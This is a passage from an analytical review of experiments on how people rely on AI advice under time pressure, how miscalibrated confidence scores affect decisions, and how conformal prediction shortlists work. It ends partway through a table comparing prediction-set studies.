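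Part of this difference is circular, because copying a bad recommendation lowers a person's score by definition. The researchers partly dealt with this by sorting people on the first half of the session and measuring scores in the second, and the pattern mostly held. But the comparison still favours the first group, because it sets the more careful half of the people with recommendations against everyone without them. The researchers couldn't split the unaided participants in the same way because they had no recommendations to copy.

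The split may also measure skill instead of trust. Someone who finds the rules hard to follow will accept more bad recommendations simply because they can't tell that they are bad. Personality questionnaires didn't clearly predict who over-relied, and people who over-relied tended to answer faster. (The researchers give a correlation of −0.04 between copying and answer time as highly significant, which is impossible with about 138 people, so the number is probably a regression slope.)

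The two groups also benefited from different timing. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who over-relied scored 55% when they saw the recommendation at once and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. People who didn't over-rely scored about the same on hard puzzles either way, and were faster when they saw the recommendation at once.

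Software could therefore track how someone responds to early recommendations, then require only people who over-rely on them to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and only on hard cases. Swaroop and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Their evidence comes from participants who received a random mix of types of help, about a third of those who received any, and they split this group further by type of person and puzzle difficulty. The approach also requires knowing in advance which cases are hard and which recommendations are bad. The researchers knew both because they had written the puzzles, but a hospital often learns the right answer late or never.

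### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology staff: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other staff member. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with help from a model.

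The model displayed its estimate of the percentage, marked the cells it had detected and showed example cells to explain the estimate. The percentage was not a confidence score. In each round, participants judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown. When the countdown ended, the screen limited what they could do.

To measure dependence on the model, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far a person had moved from their first estimate with how far they remained from the model's:

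dependence = |final − first| / (|final − model| + |final − first|)

The result is 0 for someone who repeats their first estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the model's. In between, it equals the weight of advice, but it treats other movements differently. Suppose a pathologist first says 20% and the model says 60%:

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Dependence measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
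| 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | −0.25 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the pathologist moves away from the model and still gets a positive score for dependence.

Average dependence rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but they come from the same experiment, so they don't confirm the result.

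The rise in measured dependence is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not come entirely from people relying on the model. Someone who ignores the model will still give a slightly different estimate two weeks later. If they say 20% the first time and 30% the second, and the model says 40%, their measured dependence is 0.5. A countdown makes estimates rougher, which can raise the measure even if nobody pays more attention to the model.

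In the researchers' regression, the weight on the model's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, and the weight on the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This doesn't settle whether people relied more on the model, because a rougher first estimate predicts the final one less well, and the regression then shifts some weight to the model's estimate, since both track the true percentage. A group that estimated the images twice without the model, with and without the countdown, would show how much of the rise comes from noise in the first estimates.

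The dependence measure doesn't distinguish following right advice from following wrong advice. A pathologist who moves from 20% to 40% in response to a model estimate of 60% scores 0.5 whether the true figure is 15% or 55%.

Rosbach and colleagues looked at wrong advice separately, using a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 estimates, a person who had been on the right side of the cutoff moved to the wrong side with the model. The rate was 19 in 280 both with and without the countdown. People also followed the model from the wrong side to the right side 29 times, but the paper doesn't break these down by time pressure.

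The researchers argue that time pressure made the harmful changes more severe, because the average error in those changes rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. But each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Across all estimates, the average error was lower with the model. The countdown raised it from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the model and from 11.7 to 12.2 points with it. The increase was smaller with the model, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Together, the results suggest that hurried pathologists moved somewhat closer to the model without making detectably more harmful changes.

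### Pressure before and after the advice

A deadline can leave people less time to form their own view, less time to weigh the advice, or both. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) examined the two separately in tasks involving spatial reasoning and estimating counts. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. They followed the suggestion more often when they had longer to weigh it. The effect of having less time before the first answer depended on the task.

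This seems to contradict the alien experiment, in which time pressure led to more copying. One explanation is that people in a hurry tend to stay with the first answer they have, whether it is their own or the AI's, because they need time to find reasons to reject it. The alien results fit this loosely, since time pressure raised copying by 18 points when the recommendation came with the question but by only 8 when it came after a first answer.

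An experiment on luggage X-rays also favours asking people for their own judgement first. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022), participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. Automated advice reduced the harm from time pressure only when it came after that judgement. Even then, people and software together mostly did worse than the software alone.

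Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that answering before seeing an AI's verdict didn't protect people from the effects of a deadline. About 300 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. In the timed condition, they earned a bonus for a right answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a few sentences from ChatGPT.

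The deadline lowered both RAIR and RSR with either kind of explanation, most clearly with ChatGPT's sentences (p < 0.01 for both measures). Under pressure, people accepted less of the right advice (lower RAIR) and more of the wrong advice (lower RSR). Haduong and Smith conclude that stressed people relied more on the AI, but pressure seems instead to have made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

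People also took about 20 seconds per review with the deadline, compared with 30 without it, even though the limit would have allowed most of them to work at their normal pace. A visible clock can therefore do harm even when people have enough time.

The evidence is noisier than one would expect from 300 participants. Each person judged eight reviews per condition, four with right advice and four with wrong advice. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, so a person's RAIR and RSR are each based on about two reviews. In a statistical model of all the results, the effect on RAIR had no clear direction.

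Outside the laboratory, time pressure usually comes from a backlog rather than a countdown. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, simulated this by having participants recommend jokes to customers who arrived at random during five-minute rounds. Participants were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. But University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that participants were reluctant to use the advice to make quick decisions, so the algorithm did not always save time. Similarly, adding scores to a recruiter's screen may not always clear a backlog faster, at least until recruiters trust the scores enough to stop rechecking them.

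### When a hurried person should follow the model

People are often right to follow a model more when they are under time pressure. Unaided participants in the alien experiment averaged 0.66 without the clocks and 0.51 with them, compared with the AI's 0.70. Copying the AI would have gained them 0.04 without the clocks and 0.19 with them.

Pressure can even improve results if it stops people from overruling a good model. Take the earlier example of a reviewer who keeps 95% of the right answers from a model with 93% accuracy and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, for a combined accuracy of 91.2%. If haste makes the reviewer keep 99% of the right answers and reject only 20% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to:

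0.93 × 0.99 + 0.07 × 0.20 = 93.5%

The hurried reviewer catches half as many errors but now slightly outperforms the model. Rice and Keller reported a similar result in 2009, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. Hurried people followed highly reliable automation and matched or beat its performance, while people with enough time tended to ignore the automation and did worse than it. The effect doesn't always occur, since the luggage experiments showed no such benefit even with highly reliable software.

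Following a model's advice under time pressure raises errors when the model is no better than the hurried person, or when people keep following it after they have time to do better. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay arguing for a decision. Those who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than the others when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30.

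A score for each case could help a hurried person decide when to follow the model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model's confidence is well calibrated, and its errors are unrelated to the person's. When the two disagree, their odds multiply as they did for candidates A and B in the police search. For someone who is right 85% of the time when unhurried and 65% of the time when rushed, this gives:

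| Model's confidence | Chance the model is right in a disagreement, person unhurried | The same, person rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 45% |
| 80% | 41% | 68% |
| 95% | 77% | 91% |

When the model's confidence is 80%, only the rushed person should switch to its answer. At 60%, both the rushed and the unhurried person should keep their own. Without the confidence score, a rushed person who knows only that the model is right 80% of the time would switch whenever they disagreed with it, even when it was less likely to be right than they were.

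This is what an ideal user would do, but the experiments on deadlines can't show whether real people come close. They showed participants recommendations, verdicts or estimates, and none compared the same display with and without a score, so none directly measured how a deadline changes the effect of a score. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment that combined limits of 4 and 15 seconds with the presence or absence of AI help, but it tested the help as a whole.

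A score might help hurried people, because they can read a number faster than an explanation and could use it to choose which cases deserve a longer look. But in the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, a similarity rating made people more certain of their answers without helping them reject wrong verdicts, even with no deadline. To settle the question, researchers would have to give some people only a verdict and others a verdict with a score, and hurry half of each group throughout so that habits formed at one pace don't carry over to the other. They would also need enough wrong verdicts to measure separately how often people follow right and wrong advice.

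## When a model's stated confidence is wrong

The calculation for a hurried person assumed a well-calibrated model, meaning that answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time. Designers who show confidence scores hope that people will follow the model when its score is high and think for themselves when it is low. If the scores are wrong, people who do this can end up worse off. Even accurate scores may not help, because people also have to do better than the model on the cases they decide for themselves.

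### An early test with accurate scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested well-calibrated confidence scores on 72 people. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, including age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own prediction and a model's. Half also saw the model's confidence, given as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

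The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants who did not see confidence scores switched to the model's prediction about equally often in every band. Those who saw the scores switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its prediction.

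People therefore adjusted their reliance in the right direction, but their final predictions were not detectably more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this was because people and the model struggled with the same cases. People were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, even when it was unsure. When the model was sure, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few mistakes to correct.

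Suppose a model is 95% sure on half of the cases and 55% sure on the rest. If its confidence matches its accuracy, it is right 75% of the time overall. A person who is right on 65% of both kinds of case, and takes over whenever the model is unsure, raises the combined accuracy to (95 + 65)/2 = 80%. Another person also averages 65%, but is right on 77% of the cases where the model is sure and 53% of the cases where it is unsure. If this person takes over in the same way, the combined accuracy is (95 + 53)/2 = 74%, slightly worse than always copying the model.

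The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status and telling them it had been left out. This made no detectable difference to how people used the model, which was still right on 83% of ordinary cases, compared with 84% for the full version. The experiment was also small, with 36 people seeing scores and 36 not, so it could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

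### Scores ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately gave some participants confidence scores that were too high or too low. The 252 participants guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a model's answer and confidence, and then answered again. The model was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

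In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. The researchers then asked whether the model was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Most thought the scores were about right, and only 29% of those with the underconfident model and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

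Even a person who knew all ten answers couldn't have judged the model's accuracy well, because a model that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. It takes roughly 80 checked answers to distinguish a gap between 70% and 80% accuracy from chance.

During practice in the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the model was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, showed them whether each answer was right, and reported the model's accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated model now recognised the problem.

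Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. The table converts the reported rates into the average number of answers per person, on the assumption that people only ever changed to the model's answer:

| Model's average confidence | Help during practice | Mistakes corrected by switching | Right answers lost by switching | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
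| 70% | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 points |

Without help, people with the overconfident model corrected as many of their own mistakes as people with the calibrated one, but gave up more right answers. People with the underconfident model corrected fewer mistakes. Both groups gained significantly less than the group with the calibrated model.

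With help during practice, people using the overconfident model changed half as many right answers to wrong ones. They also corrected fewer mistakes, so their overall gain barely changed (p = 0.62). For the underconfident model, help made no detectable difference to any of these outcomes. People who learned that the confidence scores were inaccurate also lost trust in the model's answers, although the answers were equally accurate in every group.

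The warning may have been part of the problem. To explain overconfidence, Li and colleagues gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real gap. Someone who took 20 points off an 80% score would treat the model as if it were right 60% of the time, and people who got the warning did behave much like those who saw 60% scores without help. They got the warning together with feedback, so it is unclear from the results which of the two made them more sceptical.

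Correcting the scores worked better than warning people about them. Participants were right about 65% of the time without the model and probably about 77% of the time with calibrated scores, compared with 70% for the model alone. Every group saw some kind of score, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the scores.

### Deferring to a score of 90%

The example in the warning can be worked through. Suppose a model gives 90% for every answer to a set of two-answer questions but is right only 70% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time has to decide what to do when they disagree. If their errors are unrelated, 100 questions look like this:

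| | If the model were right 90% of the time | With the model right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the model is right | 18 | 14 |
| Disagreements in which the person is right | 8 | 24 |
| Effect of always switching to the model | +10 right answers | −10 right answers |

The person expects to go from 80 right answers to 90 but instead drops to 70. Knowing only that the model is overconfident isn't enough to decide whether to defer to it. The decision depends on whether the model's actual accuracy is above or below the person's own 80%. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 85% of the time is also overconfident, but this person should still defer to it.

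The number of disagreements in the table is also a clue, and using it doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. A model that was right 90% of the time would disagree with this person on 26 questions, but this one disagrees on 38. Someone who disagrees with a supposedly excellent model more often than expected has reason to suspect that one of them is less accurate than they thought. The clue is weaker in practice because people often misjudge their own accuracy and tend to make some of the same mistakes as the model.

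### What readers infer from a language model's answer

Chatbots usually give no confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured that confidence as the probability the model calculated for the letter it chose. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it calculated for "true".

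In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation. They never saw the internal probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

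| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities held a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. With GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by an average of about 29 percentage points, and readers who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no more accurate.

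The choice of questions exaggerates this overconfidence. The researchers sampled questions fairly evenly across levels of internal confidence, so the set contained many hard ones, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Readers who trusted the models just as much would look less overconfident with an ordinary mix of questions. The difference in AUC is more convincing, because readers and models were judging the same answers.

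In the second experiment, the researchers changed the explanations by having the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and write a long explanation, a short one or none. They assigned these versions regardless of the model's internal confidence. The 179 readers responded strongly to the wording, and their estimates rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure".

Readers also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. But readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a long explanation (AUC 0.54) than after a single sentence giving only the answer and the model's stated confidence (AUC 0.57).

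Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound surer than they should, though they tested neither. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model may also write an explanation to fit an answer it has already given, whatever its confidence in that answer.

To see whether better wording would help, the researchers kept only the estimates in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. These were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately than estimates based on the ordinary explanations. This simulates a chatbot whose wording matches its confidence, but nobody in the experiment used such a chatbot. Regular users of one might learn to take its wording more seriously, or might stop noticing it.

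Honest wording did not improve participants' answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants' own answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When they differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Zhang and colleagues encountered the same problem, that recognising a doubtful answer doesn't help someone who has no better one. It could still help a reader who has time to look the answer up.

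The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, according to the researchers' university (UC Irvine, 2025), but it used models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models explain themselves differently, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### Stated certainty in fact-checking

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each saw eight claims with a true-or-false verdict and a certainty percentage from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from 2024. They could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict. They then had to choose, within five minutes, between using the verdict and doing more research.

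Participants used the model's verdict 62.6% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The researchers had chosen the claims so that half of the verdicts were right at either level of certainty, so participants gained nothing by relying more on the verdicts with higher certainty.

The stated certainty may not have caused the whole difference. Each claim had its own certainty, so the comparison is between two different sets of four claims, and conflicting documents could have made both the model and the participants less sure. Participants reported basing their decisions on the documents more often (68%) than on the certainty (31%). They also used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

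The scale was also confusing, much like the "confidence" percentage shown with the joint X-rays. One verdict was "false" with a certainty of 31%. The researchers calculated certainty from entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. If they used the common method of subtracting the entropy from 1, a certainty of 31% means the model gave "false" a probability of about 82%.

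Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this experiment with the same figures, so it does not independently confirm the result. Sun notes that the researchers chose the 50% dividing line themselves, and that people differ in what they regard as high or low certainty.

### Probabilities or written reasons

A language model can also give its reasons, which may be more useful than a number. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each of 80 participants answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them:

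| What people saw with the model's answer | Followed it when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw ChatGPT-5's explanations was more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time. They followed more of the model's right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, so they were not simply more trusting. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was large (p < 0.001).

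However, the experiment is a poor test of calibrated probabilities because the researchers fixed the model's accuracy at 60%. In a companion study with visual puzzles, they did this by choosing which questions to include, which can make well-calibrated scores overconfident. Suppose a model gives 90% on each of 100 questions and gets 90 of them right. If a test uses six of the questions it got right and four it got wrong, the scores will still be 90%, but only 60% of the answers will be right. Participants who doubted the probabilities may therefore have had good reason.

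On the puzzles, by contrast, the group that saw probabilities had the highest accuracy, at 60.5%, but that accuracy was not detectably different from that of the groups that saw the answer alone or with an explanation. In another puzzle experiment, 27 people saw the model's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

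Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also found that explanations did not help. They asked 320 people to predict either a person's income or whether a student had passed a course, using predictions GPT-4o had made in March 2025. Explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy did not change meaningfully, whether the explanations were neutral or extremely persuasive.

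Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text of the question and find the step that fails. But an argument that a married 50-year-old manager probably earns a lot may be sound and still wrong about a particular manager. On tasks like predicting income, a calibrated confidence score is more informative than a fluent explanation, because the reader can't tell from the explanation how often such arguments turn out to be right.

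### Effects on people's confidence in themselves

A displayed score can also change how sure people are of their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *As Confidence Aligns*, a year after their experiment with city photographs. In three rounds of 40 cases, 270 people predicted incomes from census data. Participants worked alone in the first and last rounds. In the middle round, they gave their own prediction and confidence for each case and then saw the model's. The model was right on 80% of these cases and its confidence averaged 80.4%, while people were right about 64% of the time on their own.

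Participants stated their confidence before they saw the model's score for the same case, so the score could influence them only through earlier cases. Their average confidence still moved closer to 80.4% in the middle round, and it was also closer in the last round, without the model, than in the first. Their accuracy did not change. The shift in confidence was about the same whether the model gave advice, shared the decision or made it alone.

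In the middle round, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the model, so moving closer to the model's confidence widened the gap between their own confidence and their accuracy. In the first round, more accurate people were slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this link was not detectable in the later rounds.

Some participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Their confidence shifted less than other participants' did, and by the last round it was not detectably closer to the model's stated confidence than at the start. Outside experiments, people often get such feedback late or not at all.

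The experiment doesn't firmly establish that the model's scores caused the shift, because everyone saw scores. People might have become more confident just from practice. Li and colleagues reply that some participants who started out more confident than the model became less confident. But people whose average confidence is extreme in one round tend to have a less extreme average in the next, even if nothing influences them. Every participant also saw the same average score. A better test would show some people a model that averages 60% confidence and others a model that averages 90%, because only the scores could then make the two groups differ.

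If the effect is real, it undermines systems that choose between a person's answer and a model's by comparing their confidence. In one version of the experiment, the software automatically used the answer with the higher confidence. Under that rule, someone who is right 64% of the time but has picked up the habit of reporting 80% confidence will overrule the model whenever its score is in the 70s, even though the model is more likely to be right.

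People who only received advice also moved their confidence closer to the model's. The average gap fell from 7.9 points before they saw the model's advice on each case to 3.0 points afterwards. By the odds calculation used for candidates A and B, a person who is 64% sure and has independent evidence should end at 88% if a model with 80% confidence agrees, so repeating the model's 80% would be too cautious. If the model disagrees, the person should give its answer only 69%, so 80% would be too confident.

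### How well calibrated language models are

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that false statements, stereotypes and wasted reasoning on easy sums are all forms of miscalibration, or wrong confidence. It gives the example of GPT-4o, an older model, which may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. It also argues that the usual measures, which compare confidence with accuracy on fixed questions, miss much of what matters when a model works as an agent and must decide whether to act, check its work or ask for help.

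Someone choosing among answers needs to know which ones are likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that earlier research concentrated on calibration, where results have often been good, and paid less attention to whether scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In the studies it reviews, the AUC, which measures this separation, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The paper estimates that a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring the rate down to 5%. Out of 75 right and 25 wrong answers, a user would be left with about 37 right ones and two wrong ones.

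These AUC figures come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and the newest model in the user experiments above is ChatGPT-5. Neither the figures nor the experiments show how well the leading models of late 2026 state their confidence.

A badly calibrated score can still help a user decide which answers to check, because only the order of the scores matters for this. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and a user has time to check one answer in ten. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, which is a standard assumption, checking the answers with the lowest scores would catch about 39% of the errors at an AUC of 0.78, the figure for GPT-4o mini's internal confidence. A user who instead checked the answers that sounded least convincing, with the AUC of 0.59 that readers achieved, would catch about 16%. Checking at random would catch 10%.

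## Showing a shortlist instead of scores

A display can also replace the scores with a shortlist called a prediction set. Unlike the candidate list from a face search, a prediction set comes with a stated chance of containing the right answer.

The best-known way to build such a shortlist is *conformal prediction*. It turns a model's probabilities into lists with an overall error rate that the designer chooses in advance, and it works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

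### Building the list

1. The designer sets aside examples with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A probability of 0.90 becomes a score of 0.10, and one of 0.05 becomes 0.95, so high scores mean the model did badly.
3. The designer chooses an error rate α and sorts the n scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
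4. For a new case, the software calculates the same score for every possible answer and keeps those that score no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. Say this is 0.80, and the model gives four possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
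| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| C | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The doctor sees A and B. A cut-off of 0.80 keeps every answer with a probability of at least 20%, so if the model gave A 85%, the list would contain only A. With six or more options, every probability can fall below 20%, leaving the list empty.

The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time if the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. When the new case's score for its true answer is ranked with the 99 old scores from lowest to highest, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true answer is on the list.

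This argument holds however good or bad the model is. An overconfident model often gives the true answer a tiny probability, which raises the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

But the guarantee fails if new cases differ from the old ones, for example because a hospital has bought a different scanner. It also fails if researchers hand-pick the cases. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports that the guarantee broke this way in an earlier human experiment by Babbar and colleagues, who selected images to highlight cases where the model's first answer was wrong.

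### What 90% coverage leaves open

*Coverage* is the share of lists that contain the right answer, and the guarantee applies only to the average. If lists cover 97.5% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and 80% of cases are easy, overall coverage is:

0.80 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 90%

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that no method can guarantee 90% for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. A designer can guarantee it for each of several groups, such as age groups, by calculating a separate cut-off for each one, but this requires enough examples from every group.

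Short lists can be less reliable than the stated rate. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models on multiple-choice medical questions, and the share of lists that contained the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting. But at a target of 90%, when the model Qwen produced a list with only one answer, that answer was right for 84% to 87% of the English questions and only 71% to 78% of the Arabic ones. Lists that contained every option made up the difference, because they always include the right answer. A doctor who reads a one-answer list as "90% sure" would therefore be too confident.

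### Choosing only from the list

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed requiring people to choose from the list, so that they don't have to judge when to trust the model. A person's accuracy is then:

coverage × share of complete lists from which the person picks the right answer

If a shortlist omits the right answer, anyone who chooses from it will be wrong. Raising coverage makes such omissions rarer but also makes the lists longer, so people have more wrong answers to rule out.

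Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the idea on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices. The participants sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, truck or clock. On their own, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the model. The formula shows how well they had to use the lists:

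| Coverage | Right picks from complete lists needed to match people alone | The same, to match the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 77% | 86% |
| 95% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 84% | 94% |
| 80% | 95% | Impossible |

In one version of the test, participants could choose only from the list. In the other, they could also select "Other" and give an answer not on it. If a list was empty, participants in both versions could choose from all 16 categories. Restricting participants to the list gave higher accuracy at every error rate at which the system performed well. When a list contained the right answer and the picture was not too easy, people found the answer more often if there were fewer alternatives.

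Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the advantage of forced choice by comparing two counts from the free version, in which people could choose answers outside the list. People got a picture wrong when the right answer was on the list more often than they got one right when it was missing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) repeats this explanation. But the first count includes people who picked a wrong answer from the list, which forced choice doesn't prevent. The relevant errors are those in which people chose an answer outside a list that contained the right one.

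Such errors could still explain the result, because most lists contain the correct answer. At 95% coverage, only five lists in 100 omit it. If leaving the list lets people answer two of those five correctly but makes them miss three of the other 95 that they would otherwise have got right, they end up with one fewer correct answer overall.

The researchers also found an efficient way to choose the coverage. The 120 set-aside pictures give 120 possible cut-offs, and testing each one on people would be slow. They assumed that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on any shorter list that contains it. Each response then shows how that person would have done with at least half of the remaining cut-offs, so they need about seven responses instead of 120. The assumption can't be checked directly, because someone who has already judged a picture can't judge it afresh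 with a different list, but the method found good cut-offs in their data.

Requiring people to choose from the shortlist still harms some who would have been right alone. If the list contains the right answer in 90% of cases, someone who would be right 76% of the time alone, even when the list omits the answer, loses 7.6 right answers in every 100 cases. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how a designer can cap the rate of such harm, with some loss of overall accuracy. Losing a few right answers may be acceptable when labelling photographs, but a doctor who can see that the right diagnosis is missing needs some way to enter it.

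### Three answers every time, or as many as needed

A conformal list also varies in length, which shows how uncertain the model is. Cresswell and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing conformal lists with lists that always contained the model's top three answers. They recruited 450 people for three tasks and split them into groups of 50. For each task, one group had no help, one saw conformal lists, and one saw top-three lists. The groups with lists also saw how often such lists contained the right answer, but no probabilities or ranking, and they could choose an answer that was not on the list.

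The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to:

| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Coverage of three-answer lists | Coverage of conformal lists | Average length of conformal lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
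| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

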